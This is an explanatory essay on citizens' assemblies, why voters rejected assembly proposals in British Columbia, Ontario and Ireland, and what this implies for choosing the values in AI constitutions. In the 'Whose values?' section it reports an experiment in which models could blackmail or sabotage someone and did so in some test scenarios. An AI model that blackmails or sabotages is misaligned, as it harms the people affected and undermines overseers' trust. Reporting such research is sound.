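# Why the public often rejects what citizens' assemblies recommend, and what this means for setting the values of AI systems

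## What is a citizens' assembly, and why would an AI company want one?

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen largely by lot, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and recommend a decision. Most have about 50 to 200 members, according to Schmidt and Aitken's briefing for the Scottish Parliament, *Citizens' Assemblies*. Researchers also call such a group a deliberative mini-public, a term that includes smaller formats like the citizens' jury. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), a paper on how to draw the members fairly, notes that Ireland has held assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, France has held one on climate change, and Brussels and Paris have set up permanent ones.

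The wider public, meaning everyone affected by a decision who did not take part in the assembly, does not always accept the result. The Irish assemblies on marriage and abortion led to constitutional change, but in a 2007 referendum Ontario voters rejected the new electoral system that an assembly had recommended. Companies that build AI systems have since taken an interest in public deliberation, because they too write rules for many people who did not help write them.

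### From invitation to recommendation

An assembly begins with a question from the public authority that commissions it. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė compared deliberative processes in many countries for a 2020 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. They report practitioners' advice that the question should leave room for several answers, include the trade-offs, and never be one that a yes or no would settle. In a later referendum on the assembly's proposal, however, voters can only answer yes or no.

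The members are chosen in a two-stage draw, which the OECD calls a civic lottery. The authority first invites a very large random sample of residents, and those willing to take part form a pool of volunteers. The organisers then draw the members from this pool by lot, while ensuring that the final group matches the population on a few traits, usually gender, age, region and some measure of income or education. *Maximally Random Sortition* describes a simple but slow version of this second draw, in which the organisers pick the required number of names at random and start again if the group misses any quota. This would take far too long in practice, so the paper supplies an algorithm that reaches the same result faster.

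Organisers use quotas because people who come forward without being invited are not typical of the population. Open meetings attract a crowd that is older, more male, better educated, richer, whiter and more urban than the population, and Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė conclude that random selection gives a more mixed group than any other way of recruiting. The group still matches the population only roughly, because organisers can balance a small group on only a handful of traits at once, as *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* points out.

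Schmidt and Aitken divide the meetings into three phases, following the Electoral Reform Society, a British campaign group. In the learning phase, members hear from experts and question them. In the consultation phase, campaigners from each side put their case. Members then deliberate among themselves and decide on their recommendations. The processes in the OECD's data, which include citizens' juries as well as full assemblies, averaged 3.7 full days of meetings over 6.6 weeks. Experts came to present and answer questions in 79% of them, but only 35% gave members the right to ask for more information and invite their own speakers. That seems low, because the organisers choose the experts and the reading material, and outsiders who distrust the organisers will want to know that members could look elsewhere.

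Facilitators run the discussion, much of it in small groups, and try to make sure everyone speaks. The OECD distinguishes deliberation from debate, where each side wants to win, and from bargaining, where people trade concessions. Members who deliberate weigh evidence in search of common ground. They aim for a "rough consensus", a proposal that a large proportion of them can at least live with, and they vote either while working toward it or as a fallback if they can't agree. A lopsided final vote may therefore include a fair number of members who can live with the proposal but don't much like it, and voters who later read that the assembly was nearly unanimous can't easily tell how many members felt that way.

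The assembly then gives its recommendations to whoever commissioned it. In the vast majority of cases they are advisory. The authority should respond and give its reasons, but it can reject the recommendations. A recommendation is honoured if the final decision-maker adopts it, and by the OECD's figures, many are. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had implementation data for 55 cases. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these cases, every recommendation in 36%, and none in six cases. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė want more data before drawing a firm conclusion. The count also gives minor and major recommendations equal weight, so an authority can score well while ignoring the most important one.

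Sometimes the government or parliament puts an assembly's recommendation to a referendum, which leaves the final decision to voters. Most voters haven't followed the assembly's process or discussed the results with its members. Officials usually have followed the process, and in two thirds of the OECD's cases they discussed the results with the members face to face.

### The deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin devised a related format, the deliberative poll, in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the steps. Researchers survey a random, representative sample of the population on an issue, then invite members of the sample to spend a weekend together and send them balanced briefing materials in advance. The participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and develop questions for competing experts and political leaders, who answer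 them. They then take the original survey again. The poll produces two sets of results for each survey question, one from before the weekend and one from after. Participants are not asked to agree on anything, and they write no recommendations.

The shifts can be large. In a 2011 poll in South Korea, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. In Sofia in 2007, the share who thought that Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, although the share who thought that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60% to 69%. Stanford University presents such results as what the public would conclude if people had the chance to become better informed and more engaged. But if the Korean sample matched the country at the start of the weekend, and national opinion did not change, the participants ended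 the weekend 35 points away from the people they were supposed to represent.

### The mirror and the filter

*Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont 2017) examines that gap and names two claims people make in favour of assemblies. The mirror claim is that an assembly resembles the public it was drawn from. The filter claim is that an assembly's views are better considered than the public's, because its members studied and discussed the question. Advocates tend to make both claims together, and they need both if they want people outside the assembly to treat its result as having some authority over them.

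An advocate who relied only on the filter would argue that voters should listen to the members because the members know more than the average voter. But specialists know even more, so that is no reason to give the seats to a random group of laypeople with a few days' preparation. Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, adds that if quality is all that counts, organisers might as well invite some foreigners, or exclude citizens who are likely to be biased, as courts do when they pick a jury. If the advocate relied only on the mirror, an ordinary opinion poll would do, since it shows what people actually think at a fraction of the cost.

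Together, the two claims let the advocate make a much stronger argument to an outsider: people like you looked into this properly and reached this conclusion, so you probably would have too. The outsider then has a reason to go along with it without repeating the work.

Lafont thinks the two claims conflict. The members resemble the public when they arrive, but the meetings are meant to change their minds. When that happens, they no longer resemble the public in their views on the question, which is the only resemblance that matters for the decision. Her second objection applies even if nobody changes their mind. On a contested question, a representative sample of the public will contain a majority and a minority who heard the same evidence. An outsider cannot tell which side she would have joined until she looks at the arguments, and by then she is relying on her own judgement rather than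 the assembly's. Lafont observes that somebody who trusts Planned Parenthood on women's reproductive health cannot also trust the opposite advice of the Pro-Life Action League.

This second objection is strongest when a dispute is about values. When a proposal is merely technical or unfamiliar, the fact that people like you looked into it is still a reason to take it seriously, though well short of an obligation to obey.

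### How a recommendation can fail with outsiders

An assembly can fail simply because people never hear of it. The Citizens' Assembly of Scotland sat from 2019 and published 60 recommendations in January 2021. Schmidt and Aitken report that researchers who evaluated it found that public awareness stayed low throughout. If a proposal from an assembly like that went to a referendum, most voters would judge it like any other proposal on the ballot. Lafont argues more generally that voters who know nothing of the deliberation decide on the uninformed opinions that the assembly was meant to improve on, so the benefit of deliberating is lost.

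People may also hear of the recommendation and disagree with it. They may know the assembly's reasons but give them less weight than the members did. More publicity does not resolve this disagreement, and could make it worse by alerting opponents.

The most serious failure occurs when people disagree with a decision and also deny that the process had any right to bind them. They may protest, refuse to comply, or campaign to undo the decision.

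Studies of assemblies measure several things that are easy to confuse. Persuasion is a change in an outsider's opinion of a proposal because an assembly recommended it. Acceptance is an outsider's willingness to live with a decision they still dislike, which political scientists call losers' consent when that person is on the losing side. Perceived legitimacy is how fair and acceptable survey respondents judge a decision process to be. Their judgments don't settle whether the process really is legitimate, which is a matter for argument.

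A driver who opposes a congestion charge may still oppose it after learning that an assembly backed it. The assembly has not persuaded her, but if she thinks the procedure was fair and pays without complaint, she has accepted the decision. Her neighbour might come to support the charge after reading the assembly's report and still think that people chosen by lottery shouldn't make law. *Scaling up* (Germann et al., 2022) describes perceived procedural fairness and acceptance of the decision as key elements of perceived legitimacy. The study focuses on people who dislike the decision, because those who like it will probably call the process fair and accept the outcome however it was reached.

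A referendum defeat is evidence of how aware voters were and whether they were persuaded. It is almost no evidence of whether people will accept a decision they opposed, because the proposal's opponents got their way. Acceptance can be tested only when a decision goes through against somebody's wishes.

### Whose values?

An AI constitution is a written statement of the values and rules that a developer trains a model to follow. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* (2026) the final authority on its vision for its Claude models. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) put its length at about 20,000 words on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The text enters training mostly through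 material that models generate from it. Anthropic has Claude produce documents about the constitution, conversations to which it is relevant, replies that fit it and rankings of possible replies, and can then train later models on all of these. In one experiment, reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude drafted answers to users who faced an ethical dilemma, then rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Models were then tested in scenarios where they could blackmail or sabotage someone. Those trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of scenarios, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which spec was covered in documents they had trained on earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI both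 concede that their models do not yet fully follow what the companies have written.

Somebody has to decide what goes into the text, and a more intelligent model does not remove that need. As OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts it, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". At present the companies decide. OpenAI's staff propose and approve changes, taking public feedback into account, and Anthropic consulted outside experts. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates the technical problem of making a model follow given values from the normative problem of choosing them. It contrasts "epistocratic" approaches, which leave the choice to those who know most, with democratic ones. A developer who leaves the choice to experts invites the question that Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, asks of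 both judges and AI models: whose values? The question matters because frontier models reflect a relatively narrow set of human values, according to a finding cited in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). An opinion poll would draw on a wider range of people, but it would collect first reactions to matters that few of them have thought about, such as when a model should refuse a request. An assembly promises both to mirror the public and to filter its first reactions through deliberation, which is roughly what such a company needs. The company, however, still decides what to adopt. Unlike Ontario's voters, the wider public gets no referendum in which to reject the text, so anyone who dislikes the result is in the position of having lost a vote that was never held.

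## Why did British Columbia and Ontario vote down their assemblies' electoral systems?

British Columbia decided to review its voting system after two strange elections. In 1996 the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP) stayed in power with 3% fewer votes than the Liberals, and in 2001 the Liberals won 77 of the 79 seats with 57% of the vote. Such results can happen under first past the post, where each district elects only the candidate with the most votes. Gordon Campbell, the Liberal leader, had promised reform before the 2001 win. His government gave the question to a citizens' assembly and agreed to hold a referendum on any new system it recommended. Ontario later copied the arrangement. Both provinces kept first past the post, although a majority in British Columbia voted for change in the first of its two referendums.

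### British Columbia in 2005

British Columbia's assembly had 160 members: a man and a woman from each of the 79 districts, plus two Aboriginal members. They spent six weekends in early 2004 learning about electoral systems, then held 50 public hearings and deliberated in the autumn. Redekop (2005), in *An Assessment of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*, reports three votes. On 23 October, the members preferred the single transferable vote to a mixed member system by 123 to 31. The next day they voted 142 to 11 against keeping first past the post and 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote to the province.

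Under the single transferable vote (STV), voters rank the candidates, and each district elects several members (two to seven in British Columbia's version). A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota. Redekop's example is a district with two seats and 30,000 voters, where the quota is 10,001, the smallest number that no more than two candidates can reach. Suppose one candidate gets 12,000 first choices. Her surplus of 1,999 votes goes to her voters' next choices. All 12,000 ballots transfer, each worth 1,999/12,000 of a vote, or about a sixth. If seats remain and nobody else has reached the quota, officials drop the candidate in last place and transfer that candidate's ballots to the voters' next choices, continuing until they have filled every seat.

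The mixed member proportional system (MMP) gives each voter two votes, one for a local candidate and one for a party. Extra members from party lists then bring each party's share of all seats close to its share of the party vote.

Redekop, who had argued for a mixed system at one of the hearings, thought the members had ignored the public, and he would have preferred a panel of experts. By his count, about 60% of the 1,603 written submissions favoured MMP and only 3% favoured STV. But the submissions came from people who chose to write in, so they are a poor guide to what the province wanted.

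In the referendum of 17 May 2005, the ballot question was whether British Columbia should change to the single transferable vote (STV) "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform". The proposal won 57.7% of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. It failed because the government required 60% of the vote across the province, as well as a majority in at least 60% of the districts.

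In 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the assembly's proposal, but it failed because it fell short of the required threshold. Peter MacLeod, whose company runs citizens' assemblies, asks in National Magazine's *Breaking the democratic deadlock* how often a Canadian government wins that share of the vote. The Liberals stayed in office with 46% in the election held the same day.

A supermajority rule can be defended on the grounds that electoral rules outlast the government that introduces them, and that a narrow majority could easily reverse itself a few years later. LeDuc, Bastedo and Baquero (2008), in *The Quiet Referendum*, grant that there are arguments on both sides. The political scientist Dennis Pilon (2010) is more critical. In *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia*, he says that no compelling legal or historical precedent required the rule, and that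 many observers saw it as Campbell's concession to opponents of reform in his own cabinet. Other scholars he cites deny that the politicians designed the rule to make reform fail.

In a poll the month after the vote, 47% of respondents said the proposal had failed, 39% wanted the government to introduce STV anyway and 14% were unsure. Some people who had voted yes probably accepted the 60% rule, but the poll doesn't show how many because it covered the public as a whole. The government chose to hold a second referendum on the same proposal.

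### Did knowing about the assembly make people vote yes?

In one poll from the last days of the 2005 campaign, 66% of respondents said they knew nothing or very little about STV. Voters who know little about a proposal usually reject it, so the 57.7% vote in favour is surprising.

Cutler, Johnston and colleagues (2009) suggest in *Deliberation, information, and trust* that voters who had no time to study an electoral system, and had reason to distrust politicians, could rely on an assembly whose members had no seats to protect.

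Their surveys fit this idea. *Dr. Fred Cutler* (2009), a reform supporter's notes on a talk by Cutler, reports that in January 2005 about half of respondents knew of the assembly, some 30% knew that a referendum was coming and about 20% had a working knowledge of STV. During the campaign, awareness of the referendum rose to between 50% and 60%, while awareness of the assembly hardly changed. *Who Killed BC-STV?* (Carty, Cutler and Fournier, 2009) reports that people who knew about the assembly and its deliberations were far more likely to vote yes.

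People's beliefs about the assembly's members also mattered. Those who thought the members wanted what was best for the province were 22.8 percentage points more likely to vote yes. The difference was 12.8 points for those who thought the assembly represented "people like me", and 7.6 points for those who thought its members had become experts.

Cutler and colleagues divided voters into two groups. The larger group, roughly three fifths according to *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (Warren and Gastil, 2015), distrusted elites and mainly wanted to know whether the assembly's members were ordinary citizens like themselves. The rest also wanted to know whether the members were competent, and for them an understanding of STV itself counted for more. In the previous section's terms, most voters responded to the mirror claim, and a minority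 also needed the filter claim.

Cutler also estimated that STV would have won 80% of the vote if everybody had understood both the assembly and the proposal. This figure is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that people who had never heard of the assembly would have voted like those who had, once they learned about it. The surveys can't show this.

A correlation between knowing about the assembly and voting yes has at least two other explanations. People who follow politics closely were more likely to have heard of the assembly, and they were probably also more likely to remember the elections of 1996 and 2001 and want a different system. Or the influence may have run the other way, since someone who already liked the proposal had a reason to look up the people behind it and to think well of them. This is a particular problem for the largest of the three differences, because agreeing that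 "the members wanted what's best for the province" is close to judging their recommendation. Controlling for education or political interest would help with the first explanation but much less with the second. To separate cause from effect, researchers have to tell some people about an assembly and not others, as later experiments on persuasion did.

### The real rejection, in 2009

In the second referendum, on 12 May 2009, only 39.1% voted for STV, and it won a majority in just seven districts. This time the proposal would have lost even under simple majority rule.

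Carty and colleagues surveyed voters again and found little support for opponents' claim that voters had learned more about STV and come to dislike it. Awareness of the referendum had risen from 56% to 66%, but scores on a test of facts about STV had barely improved. The average respondent got 2.5 of the 6 questions right, and more than a third said they knew nothing about the system. Among voters who did not support the Liberals, those who knew more still liked STV more. The public had not come to favour first past the post in general either. Three quarters still thought it unacceptable for a party to win most of the seats without most of the votes.

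Support for STV fell most among Liberal voters, who had split evenly in 2005. It dropped by 30 points, leaving one in five in favour. Support also fell from 63% to 43% among voters who had not yet chosen a party. Among NDP and Green voters it dropped by less than 5 points and stayed above 60%. Carty and colleagues found that Liberals had become more favourable to single-party government and to parties winning a majority of seats with a minority of votes. They had good reason to be, since their party had now won twice in a row under the existing rules.

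The assembly's influence had also almost vanished. In 2009 people voted mainly on their views of STV itself, and those who knew about the assembly were no longer much more likely to vote yes. Warren and Gastil take this as support for their theory that voters had earlier trusted the assembly instead of studying the question themselves. By 2009, they argue, the public had forgotten the assembly. Their explanation is plausible, but other things had also changed since the first referendum. The Liberals had grown more confident, the campaigns had more money and the question on the ballot was different.

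The new ballot question may itself have reduced support. In 2005 voters could say yes or no to a system that the assembly had "recommended", and the ballot did not mention the existing one. In 2009 they had to choose between "the existing electoral system" and a system that the assembly had merely "proposed". Carty and colleagues suspect that the explicit choice made Liberal voters see STV as a threat to their government, and that the wording had most effect on the third of voters who learned of the referendum only in the polling booth. They could explain about two thirds of the fall in support by other factors, and they attribute the rest to voters seeing the choice differently, perhaps because of the wording. That attribution is a guess, because nobody tested the two versions on comparable groups of voters.

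The 2009 ballot question still named the Citizens' Assembly, but the name seems to have little influence if people no longer know what the assembly was or who sat in it. This is one reason not to rely on the ballot to publicize an assembly.

### Pilon's explanation: politicians and nervous partisans

Pilon used the same surveys but drew a different conclusion. He agrees that the public knew little in both years and that a good opinion of the assembly helped the yes side in 2005. But he gives more weight to how politicians managed the process and how secure each party's supporters felt.

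His evidence on the first is mostly government decisions. The government took so long to set up the assembly that only about six months remained to publicise its proposal. It spent $5.5 million on the assembly and $800,000 on advertising and communication for the referendum, though Pilon takes the second figure from another scholar. It also set the 60% threshold. For the second vote, it borrowed the form of the ballot question from Ontario, where reform had lost heavily in 2007, and replaced "recommended" with the weaker "proposed".

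Pilon's second argument is that many voters chose STV as a kind of insurance, because the elections of 1996 and 2001 had given supporters of both main parties reason to fear the next result under the existing system. The 2005 election then produced a normal result, with a Liberal government facing a sizeable NDP opposition. The fear passed, and Liberal supporters in particular no longer saw a need for STV.

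Pilon mostly agrees with Carty and colleagues. Both treat the Liberal swing as central to the 2009 result and attribute it to the party's improved position. They disagree about how much the assembly mattered. Carty and colleagues consider its loss of influence a key reason for the defeat, while Pilon considers it secondary and attributes the 2005 result more to an unstable party system than to the public's trust in fellow citizens.

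Pilon's argument about the politicians explains the 2005 result much better than the 2009 one. The threshold and the small publicity budget hurt reform in 2005, when it won a majority. Before the second vote, the government gave each side $500,000 to campaign and promised a map of the new districts, but support fell by almost 19 points. Of the decisions Pilon lists, only the change to the ballot can help explain that fall, and its effect is unknown.

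His argument about insecurity has a gap too. If the 2005 election reassured supporters of both main parties, NDP voters should also have drifted back to first past the post, but they hardly moved. Perhaps supporters of an opposition party never feel very secure. The argument also doesn't explain why nervous voters would have chosen an electoral system as insurance when most of them didn't understand it. One good reason would be that 160 fellow citizens with no party to protect had recommended it. On that reading, the bad elections made people want a change and the assembly made this particular change look safe, so both were needed. The surveys are consistent with this, though they can't prove it.

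### Ontario in 2007

Ontario's assembly had 103 randomly chosen members, one from each district, and a chair. They met from autumn 2006 to April 2007. They followed much the same programme as British Columbia's assembly and settled on the same three priorities: local representation, a fair match between votes and seats, and choice for voters. Yet they preferred MMP to STV by 75 to 25, whereas British Columbia's assembly had preferred STV. They then chose MMP over the existing system by 86 to 16 and voted 94 to 8 to recommend it to the province.

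LeDuc and colleagues point to small differences that may have led British Columbia's assembly to choose STV and Ontario's to choose MMP. British Columbia's staff suggested working out the details of STV first because it was simpler to design, and the chair ruled out changing the number of seats, which MMP tends to require. Ontario's members could enlarge the legislature, and one of the first documents they received was an official report that recommended MMP for Canada. Both assemblies agreed almost unanimously that first past the post should be replaced, but an outsider who trusted people like herself to study the alternatives would have got a different answer in each province. This casts some doubt on the idea that an assembly shows what the public would conclude if it had the time.

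Members of Ontario's assembly expected voters to object to having more politicians. Their plan would enlarge the legislature from 107 seats to 129, in a province where an earlier government had gained popularity by cutting the number of politicians. They limited the increase by reducing the local seats to 90 and adding only 39 from party lists, but that probably wasn't enough. In a poll of 611 people that a pro-reform group commissioned that April, 41.6% found the prospect of more politicians and higher costs a very convincing argument against the plan. Only the complaint that people had too little information was rated very convincing by more people, at 42.2%.

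The referendum on 10 October 2007 was Ontario's first since 1921 (Rose, 2007, *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*). MMP won 36.9% of the vote and a majority in 5 of the 107 districts, all of them in Toronto. Ontario had copied the 60% threshold, but as in British Columbia's second vote, it didn't affect the result because the proposal fell short of even a simple majority.

The evidence conflicts on how much voters knew. In the April poll, four out of five people had heard little or nothing about the assembly and its proposal. In a September poll that Pilon cites, 88% knew very little or nothing about the choice. But Stephenson and Tanguay (2009), in *Ontario's Referendum on Proportional Representation*, surveyed 1,000 Ontarians just after the vote, and 65% described themselves as very or somewhat familiar with MMP. Some people surely learned about it in the last weeks. Others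 may have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that they had just voted on something they didn't understand. Respondents rated their own familiarity rather than being tested, so the 65% is best read as an upper limit.

People who felt familiar with MMP were more likely to support it. Stephenson and Tanguay used this relationship to simulate the vote at different levels of familiarity. At actual levels, their model put support at 38.6%, close to the real result. Support fell to 25.4% with everyone at the lowest level and rose to 43.9% with everyone at the highest, so on this estimate Ontario would still have voted no. The simulation has the same weakness as Cutler's for British Columbia, since it treats a correlation as a cause, but the two results are strikingly different, with support for reform at 80% in Cutler's and less than half in this one.

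Ontarians minded the existing system less than British Columbians did. Ontario had not recently seen a party win power with fewer votes than its rival. Only 43% of Ontarians in the survey thought it unacceptable for a party to win most seats without most votes, compared with three quarters in British Columbia. In Ontario, 74% were satisfied with how democracy worked in the province. According to Pilon, Cutler and Fournier found in their own Ontario surveys that voters did want seats to match votes more closely but failed to connect this wish with the proposal on the ballot. If they are right, a better campaign could have achieved more than the simulation suggests.

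Voters who know little about a proposal can take a cue from their party, but this was hard to do in Ontario. The NDP and the Greens supported MMP, the governing Liberals were officially neutral, and the Progressive Conservative leader said late in the campaign that he would vote against it. Between 45% and 60% of each party's supporters didn't know where their party stood. There was still a wide gap between the parties, as this table of Stephenson and Tanguay's figures shows.

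| Party the respondent identified with | Voted for MMP |
|---|---|
| Green | 77% |
| NDP | 69% |
| Liberal | 32% |
| Progressive Conservative | 28% |

The gap matches the parties' interests, because smaller parties stood to gain seats under MMP. But knowing their party's position made a clear difference only among Progressive Conservatives, who were less likely to support MMP if they knew their party opposed it. All these models leave most of the variation in the vote unexplained.

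The survey measured trust in government but not trust in the assembly, and 67% of respondents said they did not trust the government. The most cynical respondents were the least likely to vote in the referendum, and cynical people who felt well informed were more likely to oppose MMP, even though ordinary citizens had drawn up the plan.

The April poll gives more direct evidence. Respondents judged ten arguments for MMP, one of which was that people could trust the assembly's recommendation because 103 average citizens with no vested interest had studied the matter for seven months. That argument ranked last, with 19.2% finding it very convincing. The opposite argument, that average voters are not experts and shouldn't make such decisions, also ranked last among the nine against MMP, at 15.6%. For most people, the assembly was not a strong reason to vote either way. This doesn't necessarily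 mean they distrusted it, since few had heard of it and one sentence from a pollster couldn't inform them as well as months of news coverage.

Ontario's newspapers gave electoral reform less coverage and less support than British Columbia's had. LeDuc and colleagues counted 124 articles on the assembly, electoral reform or the referendum in three major Ontario papers, while the *Vancouver Sun* alone had run 180 during British Columbia's first campaign. Only 19% of the Ontario articles were favourable, and 45% argued against the assembly, the referendum or the reform. In British Columbia, at least 30 newspapers had endorsed STV, often because the assembly had recommended it. British Columbia's government had also mailed the assembly's report to every household. Ontarians had to request a copy, and LeDuc and colleagues say that even this became impossible shortly after the campaign began.

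Money alone would not have fixed the problem. Ontario set aside $6.8 million for public education, far more per person than British Columbia's $800,000. But the election agency that ran the campaign interpreted its job narrowly. It told people that a referendum was coming and that their vote was important, but left out the arguments for and against the proposal.

Prince Edward Island voted on MMP in November 2005 after a commission, rather than a citizens' assembly, had recommended it, and 36% of voters supported it. Pilon notes that this is close to the results in Ontario and in British Columbia's second vote.

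| Referendum | Who recommended the system | Support |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, May 2005 | Citizens' assembly | 57.7% |
| Prince Edward Island, November 2005 | Commission | 36% |
| Ontario, October 2007 | Citizens' assembly | 36.9% |
| British Columbia, May 2009 | Citizens' assembly, five years earlier | 39.1% |

Turnout on the island was only about 33%, and four votes are too few to prove much. Still, proposals from assemblies that most people had never heard of, or had forgotten, got about as much support as a proposal that didn't come from an assembly. Support was higher in only one vote, when the assembly was recent, the press liked it, and the last two elections had gone badly wrong.

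Several of the researchers became more cautious as the results came in. *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies* (French, 2012) contrasts the hopeful chapter by Cutler and colleagues with a 2011 book that three of them helped write after the two later defeats. In the chapter, they hoped that voters might trust an assembly's judgement without considering the substance of its proposal at all. The book calls the assembly a "last resort", for when most people already agree that there is a problem and that politicians have failed to solve it. It also recommends that, after they report, members stay together and argue for their proposal in public. British Columbia had already tried something like this in 2005, when most former members joined the yes campaign and held meetings in their districts. Pilon says that the results were mixed and the coverage poor, and two disgruntled members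 joined the other side.

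## Why did Irish voters follow some assemblies and reject the 2024 amendments?

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so voters decide on any constitutional change that an assembly recommends and the government takes up. They have voted on six such proposals and approved three. The proposals to allow same-sex marriage, lower the minimum age for presidents and remove the offence of blasphemy came from the Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014. A third of its members were politicians, and nearly all the rest were randomly chosen citizens. The abortion proposal came from a citizens' assembly that began work in 2016. The family and care proposals came from a later assembly on gender equality, which voted on its recommendations in 2021.

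British Columbia and Ontario had promised to put their assemblies' own plans on the ballot. Irish governments make no such promise and decide for themselves whether to hold a vote and what the text will be. In 2024, the proposed amendment on care was much weaker than what the assembly had asked for.

### Did the vote inside the room predict the vote outside?

The turnout figures in the table are from the *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* by Coimisiún Toghcháin, Ireland's Electoral Commission. The results for the three defeated proposals are from a list by the public broadcaster RTÉ (2024).

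| Proposal and year of referendum | Support inside the assembly or convention | Public Yes vote | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, 2015 | 79% | 62.1% | 61% |
| Presidential candidates from age 21, 2015 | 50% (47% against) | 26.9% | 61% |
| Abortion, 2018 | 64% | 66% | 64% |
| Removing blasphemy, 2018 | 61% | 64.9% | 44% |
| Family, 2024 | 98.9% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| Care, 2024 | 80.9% | 26.1% | 44.4% |

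Members' votes were a poor guide to referendum results. The family proposal had almost unanimous support in the assembly but lost by more than two to one, while the abortion and blasphemy proposals each had the support of less than two thirds of members and passed. According to RTÉ's list, the three largest No shares since 1937 were on care, the minimum age for presidential candidates and family, all proposals that came from an assembly or the convention.

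In May 2015, the same people voted on two proposals from the convention on the same day, and the results were 35 points apart. If voters had simply been following the convention, the results should have been similar. The convention was almost evenly split on the age limit, which gave no clear lead to voters who knew about the split, but few probably did.

Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, calls the match between the assembly's 64% and the public's 66% on abortion "a striking correlation". But the match depends on which assembly vote is used. In other votes, 87% of members opposed keeping the existing clause in full, and 57% supported replacing it with one that let parliament legislate on abortion. The 57% vote was on the question closest to the one the public later answered.

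Large majorities inside an assembly also result partly from how it writes its ballot paper. The Citizens' Assembly (2023) on gender equality started with more than 500 possible recommendations and ended with 45. An item reached the final ballot only if members had already agreed in a poll that it belonged there, and according to the assembly's report, this is why most items passed so easily. The family and care questions went through a separate process, but members again discussed drafts, asked for changes and approved the new questions before voting on them. A vote of 98.9% is therefore not very surprising, and it is weak evidence of what people who took no part in the drafting think.

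### From the assembly's care text to the government's

In Article 41.2 of the 1937 constitution, the State recognises the support that woman gives it "by her life within the home". It also promises to try to keep economic necessity from forcing mothers to take jobs and neglect their duties at home. Critics have long called the clause sexist.

The 99 members of the assembly and their chair, Catherine Day, discussed it in person and then, because of the pandemic, online. They considered two draft replacements. One recognised the principle of valuing and sharing care, and the other also committed the State to policies that reflected the principle. In an online poll, 71% of the members wanted something stronger and more binding. The assembly's lawyers and staff then wrote a version that obliged the State to take reasonable measures to support care. In April 2021, 94.4% of members voted to change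 the existing clause and 84.3% to replace it rather than delete it. 80.9% chose the new duty over a clause that only recognised the value of care.

The Joint Committee on Gender Equality, made up of members of both houses of parliament, then turned the recommendations into constitutional language. In its final report, *Unfinished Democracy* (2022), the committee kept the duty to take reasonable measures but replaced "wider community" with a reference to care outside the home and family, after hearing that the assembly's phrase had no established legal meaning. It asked for a referendum to be held in 2023.

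In December 2023 the Government of Ireland published its own text in *Government approves proposals for referendums on family and care*.

| Author of the care text | Care it covers | What the State undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, 2021 | Care in the home and the wider community | It must take reasonable measures to support this care |
| Parliamentary committee, 2022 | Care inside and outside the home and family | It must take reasonable measures to support this care |
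| Government, 2023 | Care that members of a family give one another | It will strive to support this care |

The government had dropped care outside the family and softened the duty. An Coimisiún Toghcháin thought "strive" had some force and required some positive action, but noted that the word already appears in Article 45, which nobody can enforce in court. Glennon thinks the government drafted the clause to avoid an enforceable obligation. Connolly (2025), in *What Now After the March the 8th Referendums?*, calls the reasons a matter of debate and suspects a concern about cost. The assembly had rejected, by four to one, a clause that lacked a firm duty but still covered care in the wider community.

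The family text changed too. The assembly wanted the constitution to protect forms of family life beyond marriage, and the committee proposed special care for the family, "including but not limited to the marital family". The government's text referred instead to families founded on marriage or on "other durable relationships", a phrase found in neither earlier text. Voters were never asked about a third recommendation, an explicit guarantee of gender equality, which 96.6% of the assembly's members had supported. A committee member told the Oireachtas (2024), Ireland's parliament, that the committee had proposed a wording and had hoped for more engagement on it.

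Parliament had chances to restore the stronger duty. The Oireachtas' *General Scheme of the Fortieth Amendment of the Constitution (Care) Bill 2023* (2023) records that a committee voted 8 to 4 to skip the usual scrutiny of the care bill before it was introduced. In January 2024, the lower house of the Oireachtas (2024) debated an amendment that would have required the State to provide the resources needed for care inside and outside the home, but the government's text remained. FLAC, a legal advice organisation, supported deleting the old clause and asked for a stronger replacement. On 8 March 2024, 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment.

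### Did voters reject the assembly's values?

Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024) is the best evidence on why people voted as they did. Interviewers questioned 3,557 people leaving 185 polling stations. Only 57% said they had voted No on the family amendment and 66% on the care amendment, well below the real results. The commission thinks No voters were more likely to refuse an interview. If those who refused were also angrier with the government or more attached to the old text, the survey makes No voters look more moderate than they were.

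These were the main reasons No voters gave. A dash means the reason was not among the more common answers for that referendum.

| Reason for voting No | Family | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or unsatisfactory wording | 27% | 12% |
| Lack of information or clarity | 16% | 25% |
| No need for change | 17% | 16% |
| Distrust of the government, or a protest | 7% | 6% |
| Protecting the role of mothers and women | 6% | 6% |
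| The State would have less responsibility | – | 8% |
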